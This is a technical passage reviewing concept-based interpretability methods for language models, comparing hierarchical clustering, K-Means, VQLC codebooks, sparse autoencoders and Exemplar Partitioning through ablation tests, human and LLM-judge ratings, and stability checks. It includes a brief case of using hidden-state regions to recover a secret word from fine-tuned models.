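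If removing a concept has little effect, that doesn't prove the model ignores it. On natural language inference, subtracting the most influential concept changed only 8.8% of RoBERTa's predictions. Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information is spread over several concepts, since the task requires comparing two sentences. If two concepts each contain enough information for the right answer, removing one won't change the prediction, but removing both would. One could test for this by projecting out several concept vectors together and comparing the effect with that of projecting out the same number of vectors from unrelated concepts.

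## Reading the concepts and judging them as explanations

Removing a concept's direction can show that a prediction depends on the concept, but not what the concept is about. To find that out, someone has to look at the tokens in the group and work out what they have in common. LACOAT has a standard procedure for this, and the codebook studies follow most of it.

### LACOAT's pipeline

After clustering the hidden states of the training text, LACOAT explains a prediction in four steps:

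1. Find the salient tokens, those that contributed most to the prediction. Integrated gradients starts from an all-zero input, moves to the real one in 500 small steps, and adds up each token's effect on the output along the way.
2. Map the hidden state of each salient token to a latent concept, using a trained classifier.
3. Show the concept's members. For a concept made of words, these are the words themselves. A classification token has no text of its own, so for a concept made of classification tokens LACOAT shows the sentences behind five random members.
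4. Ask a language model, here ChatGPT, to summarise what the input and the concept's members have in common.

In the last layer, the VQLC study skips the search in the first step and always explains the token that carries the model's decision.

In the fourth step, Yu and colleagues left the model's prediction out of the ChatGPT prompt. When they included it, ChatGPT's response described a relation between the input, the concept and the label whether or not the label was correct.

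In one example from Yu and colleagues, a concept gives the reader reason to doubt a wrong prediction. BERT classified a negative sentence from a film review as positive. The concept mixed praise ("manages to charm") with criticism ("never quite lives up to its promise"), and ChatGPT found no clear relation among its sentences. When the researchers replaced "laughing" with "kidding" in the review sentence, BERT classified it correctly, and the new concept contained negative opinions.

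### Assigning a new token to a concept

To assign new tokens, LACOAT trains a logistic regression classifier on the clusters, as Dalvi and colleagues did. For a new hidden state *h*, the classifier computes a score for each concept and picks the highest:

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The weights *w*ₖ and the bias *b*ₖ come from training. Assigning a token to the nearest centre is a special case of this rule. The squared distance from *h* to the concept vector *v*ₖ is

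$$\lVert h - v_k \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 - 2\,v_k \cdot h + \lVert v_k \rVert^2$$

The term ‖*h*‖² is the same for every concept, so the nearest centre is the one with the highest value of *v*ₖ · *h* − ½‖*v*ₖ‖². The nearest-centre rule therefore fixes the weights at *v*ₖ, while the classifier can learn different weights.

The extra freedom helps because Ward's method can put a point in a cluster whose centre is not the closest. Suppose there are ten points at 0, ten at 11, and one each at 4 and 6. After grouping the identical points, Ward's method joins 4 to 6 and then adds this pair to the points at 0, because the pair's mean of 5 is closer to 0 than to 11. The point 6 is then 5.17 away from its own cluster's mean of 0.83 but 5 away from the other cluster's mean, so the nearest-centre rule would put a new token at 6 in the wrong cluster. A classifier can avoid this error by placing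 the boundary anywhere between 6 and 11.

VQLC, like K-Means, doesn't need a classifier. It passes the new hidden state through its trained encoder and picks the nearest code.

When LACOAT's classifier chooses the wrong concept, the error affects what a reader sees as well as the ablation score. Yu and colleagues found that, in sentiment classification, the classifier was right for only 55% of held-out tokens in the last layer of XLM-RoBERTa. Nearly half of the explanations for this model would therefore show members of the wrong concept, though usually a similar one.

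### How people rated LACOAT

Four annotators evaluated LACOAT's explanations of 50 predictions, 28 of them correct and 22 wrong. (The paper's appendix gives the number as 100, but the published counts add up to 50.) The table shows how many explanations got a favourable answer from the majority:

| Question | All 50 | Correct predictions (28) | Wrong predictions (22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the concept related to the input? | 48 | 28 | 20 |
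| Does the concept help you understand the prediction? | 44 | 27 | 17 |
| Does ChatGPT's summary help you understand it? | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| Does the summary describe the concept accurately? | 22 | 17 | 5 |
| Is the summary relevant to the task? | 23 | 17 | 6 |

The annotators found the concepts much more useful than the summaries. When the model was wrong, ChatGPT mostly wrote that the sentences were unrelated to the concept, and most annotators did not find this helpful. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.35 for the first question to 0.80 for the last. These values are probably too high, because Yu and colleagues compared each annotator with the combined answer, which includes that annotator's own vote.

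In a second study, four annotators scored three kinds of explanation for 100 predictions: LACOAT's concepts, a list of salient tokens from integrated gradients, and the output of COCKATIEL, another concept-based method. Depending on the annotator, LACOAT scored at least as high as both alternatives on 72% to 87% of the predictions. These figures include ties, and random scores from 1 to 3 would have LACOAT tying or winning 52% of the time. The annotators also saw LACOAT's concepts from three layers but COCKATIEL's from only one, which gave LACOAT an advantage in presentation.

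These studies suggest that people can use concepts from hierarchical clustering. They did not test whether K-Means or a codebook would produce better ones.

### The same predictions under three methods

The revised VQLC paper shows what each method returns for the same prediction. One example is a business story about oil prices, which Qwen classified correctly. The token to explain is the last one in the prompt, so each method shows five sentences drawn at random from the concept:

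| Method | What the sentences are about | Sentences that mention oil |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical clustering | Economic news, including Japan's currency sales and US factory output | 1 |
| K-Means | Share prices in Tokyo and New York, US Treasury bonds | 3 |
| VQLC | Two reports on the oil price, and others on manufacturing, Treasury bonds and the dollar | 2 |

All three concepts reasonably explain why a model would call the story business news. The K-Means sentences mention oil most often, but only as a reason for share prices to move, whereas both of VQLC's oil sentences are about the oil price itself. The K-Means and VQLC concepts both include versions of the same report on Treasury bonds.

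Five sentences are too few to show which concept is more about oil. If 40% of the sentences in every concept mentioned oil, a random sample of five would contain three or more that did 32% of the time and at most one 34% of the time. A second sample could easily reverse the order of the concepts.

The methods are also hard to tell apart in a second example, a story about the software company Intuit reporting a larger loss. Qwen classified it as business news, but the dataset labels it science and technology. All three methods return sentences about share prices, profits and takeovers, which makes the model's mistake easy to understand.

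The results are worse for toxicity classification. Qwen correctly classified "I am curious how it got rated B" as non-toxic, but four of the five comments in the hierarchical clustering concept are hostile, as are three of the five in the K-Means concept. A reader could not tell from either concept that Qwen had classified the comment as non-toxic. VQLC does better, with one openly abusive comment, but its other comments have no obvious theme.

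### Rankings by language models

To go beyond selected examples, Yu and colleagues had language models rank the concepts. For each combination of model and dataset they took 50 predictions and gave three judges the text, the model's prediction and the concept from each method. In the first version, the judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat. Each judge ranked the concepts from 1 (best) to 3 by how well they supported the prediction, with ties allowed, and the majority decided each concept's rank. Yu and colleagues then averaged the ranks. The two versions of the paper have different winners:

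| Method | Settings with the best average rank, first version | Settings with the best average rank, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical clustering | 7 | 3 |
| VQLC | 4 | 8 |
| K-Means | 1 | 1 |

In the first version, the winner depended almost entirely on the dataset. Hierarchical clustering came first with all four models on AG News and with three of the four on toxic comments, while VQLC came first with all four on movie reviews. The average ranks over the 12 settings were 1.73 for hierarchical clustering, 1.78 for VQLC and 2.24 for K-Means. In three settings, the best two methods were less than 0.2 apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 50 predictions. These three settings were two of VQLC's four wins and K-Means's only win.

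Yu and colleagues redesigned VQLC between the versions and also removed stopwords and punctuation from the material. VQLC's better results may reflect better concepts, but because both changed, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the new design.

K-Means did poorly in both versions, even though its concepts did well in the ablation tests. The instructions contributed to this in the first version, because they told the judges to rank concepts made only of stopwords or punctuation lowest, and Yu and colleagues had found that fault in K-Means. This can't explain the revised results, where such tokens were no longer present and K-Means still won only one setting. The rankings are therefore some evidence that readers would find K-Means concepts less convincing, even when the concepts contain no stopwords or punctuation.

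### Agreement between the judges

The first version measured agreement on VQLC's ranks with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.57 to 0.81, which is moderate to good agreement.

The revised version uses Kendall's W, which also has a maximum of 1 but is not corrected for chance. For *n* judges who rank *m* methods,

$$W = \frac{12S}{n^2(m^3 - m)}$$

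where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each method's total rank and the average total. If the judges rank at random without ties, the expected value of W is 1/*n*, or 0.33 for three judges. For Llama on AG News, W was 0.30, so the judges agreed no more than random rankings would. The winner in that setting means very little.

The majority vote can hide such disagreement. If the three judges each ranked a concept at random, at least two would still agree 78% of the time, so most predictions would get a majority rank.

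When the three judges each gave a concept a different rank, Yu and colleagues dropped that item from the method's average. The methods' averages may therefore cover slightly different predictions, and they leave out the most disputed ones. This made little difference in the first version, where the published averages are consistent with 45 to 50 remaining items per method. Giving every dropped item a rank of 2 would not change the winner in any setting.

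Garg and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested CLVQ-VAE, their codebook that predicts a higher layer from a lower one. Four language models rated concepts from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89 and hierarchical clustering 1.68, both below 2, the rating for a concept with only some connection to the prediction. Their ratings agreed strongly on toxic comments (W = 0.90), but less on movie reviews (0.48) and AG News (0.23). Random rankings by four judges would give 0.25.

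### What the judges had to go on

The prompt in the VQLC paper has a field for each method's name, but the paper doesn't establish whether the program filled it with neutral labels or the real names. In the first version, the sample answer in the prompt uses "Method1", "Method2" and "Method3", which suggests neutral labels. If the judges received the real names, what they had learned about K-Means from other texts could have influenced them, as could the word "quantized" in the new method's name. Yu and colleagues shuffled the concepts, but this only prevents a bias towards a position in the list. Rerunning the test with random letters as names would show whether the names affected the judgments.

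The judges also saw only the ten most frequent tokens of each concept, or five random sentences if more than half of its members were classification or other special tokens. AG News has 16,000 training texts, so with 400 concepts the average concept contains about 40 of them in addition to any words, and five sentences may represent such a group poorly. Frequent tokens can also be misleading, because a concept with many rare but closely related names may look less specific than it is.

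A more basic problem is that the judges had no information about the model's computation and could only compare the concept with the text and the predicted label. A method that returned sports terms for every sports story would rank well even if the model had used other features to classify the stories.

The oil example shows how this could happen. Four of the five K-Means sentences have a New York dateline. Suppose Qwen had learned that reports from New York are usually about business and relied on this for its prediction. A concept made of New York datelines would then be the correct explanation, but a judge would probably rank a concept about oil prices above it, because oil prices match the story and so seem more plausible.

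The instructions make the judges more likely to reward a superficial match. For AG News, the first version's prompt names the predicted label and asks the judges to favour keywords that are highly specific to the topic. In the LACOAT study, Yu and colleagues withheld the label from ChatGPT because it justified any label it received, but the judges in the VQLC study were given the label. High agreement between the three judges would not remove this concern, since they have the same instructions and can all make the same mistake.

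A simple control would be a fourth concept chosen without the model's hidden states, such as the five training texts that share the most words with the input. If the judges ranked it as high as the others, the test would mainly be measuring similarity of topic. Another control would be a concept that the method had assigned to a different text on the same topic.

### People guessing the model's answer

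Garg and colleagues avoided this problem in a study with 14 human annotators. The researchers chose 19 sentences from film reviews, with roughly equal numbers of correct positive, correct negative, wrong positive and wrong negative predictions. For each sentence, the annotators saw a word cloud of the concept that a method had assigned to the most salient token. Without seeing the sentence, the model's prediction or the true label, they guessed whether the model had predicted "positive" or "negative" and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

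| | CLVQ-VAE | Hierarchical clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses that matched the model's prediction | 78.2% | 54.1% |
| Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Average confidence | 8.4 | 6.0 |

The annotators never saw the input, so matching its topic could not help them. A word cloud that reflected only the true sentiment would not have helped either, because about half of the model's predictions were wrong and the score would have been around 50%.

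Two of Garg and colleagues' examples show how a concept can reveal a wrong prediction. One review praised an actor's "decent imitation of Brando's godfather", but the model classified it as negative. The concept contained words such as "fake", "parody" and "ripped", which suggest that the model treated imitation as a fault. Another review said a film "isn't so bad" but could have been better, and the model classified it as positive. Its concept contained mild praise, such as "fine", "decent" and "enjoyed".

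The codes also separate uses of the same word by sentiment. In RoBERTa, "entertainment" in one negative review belonged to a code with 91% of its tokens from negative reviews, while in a positive review it belonged to a code with 97% of its tokens from positive reviews. A word cloud from either code would make the prediction fairly easy to guess.

The 14 annotators nearly always gave the same answer for a given word cloud (kappa 0.86), so the 266 guesses per method provide little more information than 19 guesses from one annotator. The result is roughly equivalent to 15 correct answers out of 19 for CLVQ-VAE and 10 out of 19 for hierarchical clustering. Someone guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about 1% of the time, so the CLVQ-VAE concepts almost certainly contain information about the prediction. But the difference between the methods is only about five sentences.

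The high agreement also means the wrong guesses probably came mostly from about four word clouds that misled nearly everyone. People can find a concept clear, agree on what it means and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

The comparison also put hierarchical clustering at a disadvantage. Garg and colleagues applied it to the lower layer of each pair, which is layer 8 in BERT and RoBERTa, while LACOAT normally explains predictions with the last layer. By the 90% threshold that Yu and colleagues used in the LACOAT study, 65% of RoBERTa's clusters mixed the two sentiments at layer 8, compared with 5% at layer 12. In BERT, the share fell from 88% to 22%. Word clouds from layer 8 would therefore often not clearly indicate sentiment, which may be why the annotators did hardly better than chance with them.

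CLVQ-VAE's advantage may therefore come from learning to predict the higher layer, where the sentiments are much better separated, rather than from its codebook. Showing annotators hierarchical and K-Means clusters from layer 12 would test this. It would also provide a direct human comparison of all three methods, which these studies lack.

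## Sparse autoencoders compared with clusters and codebooks

Clustering and codebooks put each hidden state into exactly one group. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is more widely used, describes a hidden state as a sum of several features. With an SAE, one token can count as French, as legal language and as part of a question at the same time, whereas a cluster's single description would have to cover all three.

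### Superposition and the SAE formula

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

Each *f*ⱼ is the direction of one feature, and *a*ⱼ is the strength of that feature in the hidden state *h*. The number of features *m* is much larger than the number of dimensions, but for any one token nearly all the strengths are zero. A space with 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the feature directions must overlap. This does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

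Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions: "French" as (1, 0), "legal" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "question" as (−0.5, −0.87). A token that is only French has the state (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so setting negative values to zero leaves only "French". A token that is both French and legal has the state (0.5, 0.87), with dot products of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Setting negative values to zero now leaves the right two features, but at half strength because their directions overlap. If all three features are active, they add up to (0, 0), and the state no longer shows which features are present.

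An SAE tries to recover such features from the hidden states alone. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector *z* contains one activation per feature, and each column of *W*_dec is a feature's direction. The function σ keeps most activations at zero. ReLU sets negative values to zero, TopK keeps only the *k* largest values, and JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold. Training minimises

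$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the activations, which pushes them towards zero. TopK SAEs don't need the second term because they limit the number of active features directly. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 dimensions, and allowed between 80 and 320 active features per token. To interpret a feature, researchers read the text that activates it most, much as they read the members of a cluster.

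### One description or a combination

Suppose a text collection covers ten languages and ten subjects. Identifying both the language and the subject of every token takes 100 clusters, or 20 SAE features. If the collection also has five kinds of document, identifying all three properties takes 500 clusters or 25 features. In general, *K* clusters provide *K* descriptions, while *K* features taken two at a time provide *K*(*K* − 1)/2, which is 79,800 for 400 features. A codebook that assigns one code to each hidden state has the same limit as clustering. Codebook Features avoids this limit by summing several codes for each state.

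With fewer than 100 clusters, a French legal token might join a cluster of French text or one of legal text, depending on which property contributes more to the distances. If it joins the legal cluster, a reader won't learn from the cluster that the hidden state also encodes the token's language.

However, an SAE's full explanation of a hidden state is harder to take in. With 160 active features per token, it consists of 160 descriptions with different strengths, whereas a cluster provides one list of examples.

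### K-Means as a restricted autoencoder

The two approaches are mathematically related. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, show that an autoencoder has the same objective as K-Means under three conditions:

1. The encoder divides the space into *K* regions and outputs a 1 for the region that contains the hidden state and a 0 for every other region.
2. The decoder is linear, with one column per region, so its output is simply that region's vector.
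3. The loss contains only the reconstruction error.

The loss is then the total squared distance from each hidden state to its region's vector, which is what K-Means minimises. An SAE generalises this by letting activations vary in size and several features be active at once.

Even an SAE with one active feature per token differs from K-Means, because the activation can scale the feature's direction vector. For example, one feature with the direction (1, 0) can reconstruct both (3, 0) and (6, 0) exactly, using activations of 3 and 6. K-Means with one centre would place that centre at (4.5, 0), which is 1.5 away from each point.

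An SAE also divides the space into regions, one for each possible set of active features. With *d* features, a ReLU SAE can have up to 2ᵈ regions, and a TopK SAE can have up to one for each way of choosing *k* features from *d*. A TopK SAE with 20 features, two of them active, can have up to 190 regions but has only 20 directions to interpret.

Sharing directions between regions reduces reconstruction accuracy somewhat. Budd and colleagues prove that, for a given set of regions, the most accurate autoencoder of this general kind uses each region's mean plus the main directions of variation within that region. Each region then has its own directions, so the third number in the code could stand for verb tense in one region and a city's name in another, whereas an SAE's "French" feature has the same direction in legal and medical text. In a small test with 100 two-dimensional points in three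 clusters, an SAE rebuilt the points more accurately than K-Means but less accurately than K-Means with one extra direction per cluster. This result concerns only reconstruction and doesn't show that SAE features are easier for people to understand than clusters.

### VQLC against pretrained SAEs

In the revised VQLC paper, Yu and colleagues compare their codebook with existing SAEs for two models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B. They used the SAEs in two ways. In the first, they turned the SAE into a clustering method by grouping tokens that had the same strongest feature, or the same set of five strongest features. They averaged the hidden states in each group and removed this direction by orthogonal projection, as they did for VQLC. In the second, they set the strongest feature or the five strongest features to zero and decoded the result back into a hidden state. The confidence changes were:

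| Model and data | VQLC | Groups by top feature | Groups by top five | Top feature off | Top five off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AG News | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.167 | 0.030 | 0.207 |
| Qwen, toxicity | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.183 | 0.103 | 0.327 |
| Qwen, movie reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.113 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| Gemma, AG News | 0.180 | 0.021 | 0.048 | 0.197 | 0.229 |
| Gemma, toxicity | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.074 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
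| Gemma, movie reviews | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

VQLC beats the groups based on the top feature in all six settings, but these groups ignore every other feature, so they lack the main advantage of an SAE. Grouping by five features produced 176,251 groups for Qwen on AG News, so many must contain very few tokens, and their averages are noisy.

Switching features off directly is a more natural test of an SAE. With five features switched off, the SAE has a larger effect than VQLC on toxicity with Qwen and on AG News with Gemma. If we count the best of the four SAE variants, VQLC and the SAEs each have the larger effect in three of the six settings, although choosing the best of four favours the SAEs.

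The result for toxicity with Qwen also depends on the measure. Switching off five features changed the model's confidence slightly more than VQLC did (0.327 against 0.304), but changed fewer of the predicted labels (28% against 57%).

The comparison is unequal because Yu and colleagues trained each codebook on hidden states from the task's own training texts, whereas the SAEs were trained on general text. All 400 codes could therefore specialise in, say, film reviews, while the SAEs had to cover many subjects, including recipes and program code. However, a pretrained SAE works on new text without further training, whereas VQLC needs a new codebook for each task. Training an SAE on the task's hidden states, or a codebook on general text, could separate the effect of the method from that of the training data.

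The interventions also differ in size. A concept vector is an average of whole hidden states, so it can contain dozens of features that the members share, and subtracting it may remove more than switching off five features does. However, an SAE rebuilds a hidden state imperfectly, and this error alone may change the model's confidence. Decoding the state with all its features left on would measure that effect.

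Yu and colleagues also report an "active rate", which they describe as the fraction of test examples on which a method's concepts are active. On AG News with Qwen, it is 0.890 for VQLC and 0.375 for the SAE groups based on the top feature. These values fit a different definition, the share of a method's concepts that occur at least once in the test data. Under that definition, multiplying the rate by the number of concepts should give a whole number, and it does, within rounding error. For VQLC, 399 × 0.8897 is 355, and for the SAE groups, 1,834 × 0.3751 is 688. The same holds for VQLC in all the other settings. But none of VQLC's three rates on Qwen corresponds to a whole number of texts in the held-out data, which contain 1,200, 800 and 856 texts.

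On this reading, the SAE's lower rate does not mean that it left most examples unexplained. The SAE had more groups in use than VQLC on AG News (688 compared with 355), but fewer on toxicity (183 compared with 310) and movie reviews (130 compared with 294).

### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow compared SAEs with a partition of hidden states from general text, which removes one of these inequalities. Her method, Exemplar Partitioning, centres and scales each hidden state. If a hidden state is then farther than a threshold from every existing exemplar, it becomes the exemplar of a new region. She sets the threshold at a percentile, such as the first, of the distances between pairs of hidden states in a sample. The program reads the text in batches and stops when a batch, usually 16,384 hidden states, produces no new exemplar.

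The exemplars never move. When Rumbelow let each region's centre follow the average of its members, some regions drifted towards the overall mean and took in most of the data. The program stores each region's average but doesn't use it to form the regions.

Her test with 500 concepts comes from AxBench, a benchmark that also has scores for SAEs and supervised methods. One of the concepts is "references to debugging processes and tools". For each concept, 144 labelled texts served to select the best region or SAE feature, and 72 others tested it. The scores, where 0.5 is chance, were:

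| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best supervised method (ReFT-r1) | 0.965 |
| Supervised probe | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Supervised bag-of-words classifier | 0.931 |
| Best of 16,384 SAE features | 0.911 |
| SAE feature that supplied the concept | 0.755 |

Four of the five thresholds Rumbelow tried beat the best SAE baseline, so the lead does not depend on a single setting. The benchmark takes its concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE features, which might seem to favour SAEs, but the 0.755 in the last row suggests that many of those descriptions don't match their features well.

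The test is weaker evidence about dividing hidden states into regions, because it scores a text by the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and the region's average, whether or not that token belongs to the region. It therefore tests the averages as directions, much as it tests SAE features. The averages matter a lot, since replacing them with the exemplars lowered the score from 0.937 to 0.832. The bag-of-words classifier uses only the words that occur in a text, so its score of 0.931 suggests that many of these concepts are easy to detect without a language model's hidden states.

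The clearest advantage of Exemplar Partitioning over SAEs is that it needs less data. It used 3.6 million tokens to build 5,796 regions, while the SAE in the comparison was trained on 4 billion, about 1,100 times as many. The saving in computation may differ, because Exemplar Partitioning compares each token with all the exemplars, while an SAE trains an encoder and a decoder.

### What a partition loses

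Another test does use region membership. Rumbelow represented each text by the share of its tokens in each region, then trained classifiers to predict properties such as sentiment, profession or programming language. The classifiers reached 82% of the accuracy of classifiers trained on the hidden states when there were 203 regions, and 90.5% when there were 20,295.

These percentages are inflated because guessing already gives an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was 0.786 with 203 regions and 0.959 with the full hidden states, so the 203 regions retain 62% of the hidden states' improvement over guessing. The 20,295 regions retain about 80%.

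Rumbelow's experiment with colour words shows that clustering can fail to give a feature its own region. She wrote prompts with a number, a colour in brackets and a final colour, such as "40 (blue) red", and grouped the hidden states of the last token. A high threshold gave three regions, one for each final colour. A lower one gave six, one for each ordered pair of colours. No threshold gave a single region for all prompts with blue in brackets. In her account, a partition separates hidden states by their strongest feature first and then splits every region by the next strongest, so the number of regions multiplies and the weaker feature never gets its own.

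Looking at the distances to several nearby regions recovers some of the weaker information that a single assignment discards. With three regions, the nearest region always matched the final colour and the second nearest matched the colour in brackets. However, the distances don't add up to the hidden state as SAE features do.

The loss is greatest when researchers edit a hidden state. One benchmark tests edits such as transferring part of Tokyo's hidden state to the token "Paris". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how well the edit changes one attribute and how well it preserves the others. A partition with 203 regions scored 0.28 using region averages, and only 0.06 on changing the attribute. Korznikov and colleagues obtained between 0.72 and 0.74 for one kind of SAE on the same model and layer. Each state has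 only one region, so replacing it changes everything the region stands for, while an SAE can change some features and leave the rest. A partition with more regions might score higher, but it would still have this problem.

SAE features and regions mostly do not correspond one to one. Rumbelow compared the 100 tokens that best matched each region's average with the 100 tokens that most activated each SAE feature. With 203 regions, about 20% of the averages shared more than half of their tokens with at least one feature, and with 20,295 regions, 11% did. Of the SAE features, 7% shared more than half of their tokens with at least one of the 20,295 averages.

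*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found a higher overlap, with half of its 510 clusters matching an SAE feature. It grouped tokens by how parts of a small model respond when those tokens get more weight in the data, so the figure doesn't apply directly to clusters of hidden states.

### Whether the same concepts return

Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) found that retraining an SAE from a different random start often fails to recover the same features, as it should if they are real parts of the model. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. TopK SAEs varied more than ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break down hidden states rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

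In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the random initialization. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the features appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% appeared in at most 5%.

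Switching off the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions than switching off the stable ones, even when four times as many were switched off. The unstable features also tended to respond to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

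About 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training. ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features, but they explained 83% of the variance in the hidden states, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with a similar number of active features.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often describe the same part of the space with different directions. In an artificial dataset, they put 20 features into a two-dimensional plane. The SAEs found the plane in every run, but the directions they found within it varied. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker, because the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space. Finding such a large region repeatedly is less impressive than finding a plane.

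The number of features probably matters too. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used SAEs with only 5 to 50 features to sort the sentences of reasoning models into categories. They averaged the hidden states in each sentence and treated the SAE as a clustering method. When they trained a 15-feature SAE from five random starts, 93.3% of its features matched between runs.

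The same doubt applies to K-Means and VQLC, whose results also depend on their random starting points. In the VQLC study, their scores usually vary little between the three seeds, but checking whether the same concepts return would require matching the clusters from different runs. Hierarchical clustering has no random start, but it usually runs on a random sample of tokens, and a new sample could produce different clusters.

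Rumbelow did match regions between runs. She built partitions from the same text in five different orders and paired each region's average with its closest counterpart in the other runs. She also found a way to predict from a single run which regions are likely to return, using the statistic

$$D_i = \log_{10}(|C_i|\,c_i^2)$$

Here |*C*ᵢ| is the number of members and *c*ᵢ is the length of the average of the members after each is scaled to length 1, so *c*ᵢ is 1 if they all point the same way. A region with 1,000 members and a *c*ᵢ of 0.5 scores 2.4, while one with five members and a *c*ᵢ of 0.9 scores 0.6. The highest-scoring fifth of regions had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 with their counterparts, and the lowest-scoring fifth had 0.59 to 0.62. A researcher could compute a similar statistic for K-Means clusters, but it may not predict stability equally well there.

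### Random networks and random directions

A second doubt concerns the readability of SAE features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, automatic tests rated these features about as interpretable as features from trained models. A clear description of a feature can therefore reflect the text rather than anything the model learned.

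When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the features that recur between runs disappeared, but the automatic tests could still give high scores. Recurrence may therefore be better evidence than a convincing description.

Clusters are open to the same objection. Even a random network gives different occurrences of "Thorpe" similar vectors, because they start from the same input vector, so clusters of repeated words could look coherent without any training. Tony Plate raised a version of this objection to Elman's averaged word vectors in 1990. Dalvi and colleagues found 87.1% of their clusters meaningful. Running the same clustering on a BERT with random weights, and giving the results to the same annotators, would show how much of that figure depends on training. The objection applies less to tests that remove a concept and measure the effect on a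 trained model's prediction.

In the first of two further tests of SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional hidden states from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them and the other three almost none. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that an SAE has found the right features.

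Second, they trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version scored close to ordinary SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), predicting properties of a text from single features (0.69 against 0.72) and the editing test (0.73 against 0.72).

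That restriction still lets training turn a direction a long way towards a real feature, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start. The version with fixed directions is a stricter control, and it did worse in two of the tests. It explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE, and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing. But it matched an ordinary SAE at predicting properties from a single feature, with both scoring 0.70 in one setting. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will fit almost any property by chance.

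The editing result also helps explain why partitions do so badly on that test. An SAE with random directions scored about twice as high as Rumbelow's 203 regions, so much of SAEs' advantage there may come from combining many directions, whether or not they correspond to features of the model.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs. The concept studies could use the same control by picking 400 random tokens as fixed centres and assigning every other token to the nearest one. If these groups changed the model's confidence as much as VQLC or K-Means concepts do, the test would not show that either method had learned anything useful.

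### Choosing a method for a task

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to reconcile the good and bad results for SAEs. They argue that SAEs are powerful for discovering concepts that nobody has specified, but less suited to acting on a concept the researcher can already name. For the latter, they cite an evaluation with 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on hidden states. An SAE's output can't contain more information about a token than the hidden state it was computed from. A supervised probe is a better choice than SAEs or clusters for detecting a known concept with labelled examples, and the AxBench scores support this.

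Peng and colleagues describe a study that used SAE features for discovery, generating hypotheses about what makes people click on news headlines. People rated these hypotheses as more helpful than those from other methods, including prompting a language model. Researchers can check such hypotheses against the headlines, so an unreliable feature does less harm than it would in a detector.

This argument favours SAEs over probes, but not necessarily over clusters, which can also reveal unexpected distinctions. Rumbelow tested this on 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. She looked for regions that contained hidden states from the trained version but none from the original model, and listed the vocabulary tokens closest to each region's average. In 17 of the 21 models, some region had the secret word among its top four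 tokens, and in two others a region had closely related words. Finding the right region without knowing the word is harder. Choosing the two regions that had gained the most hidden states would have included it in only 13 models.

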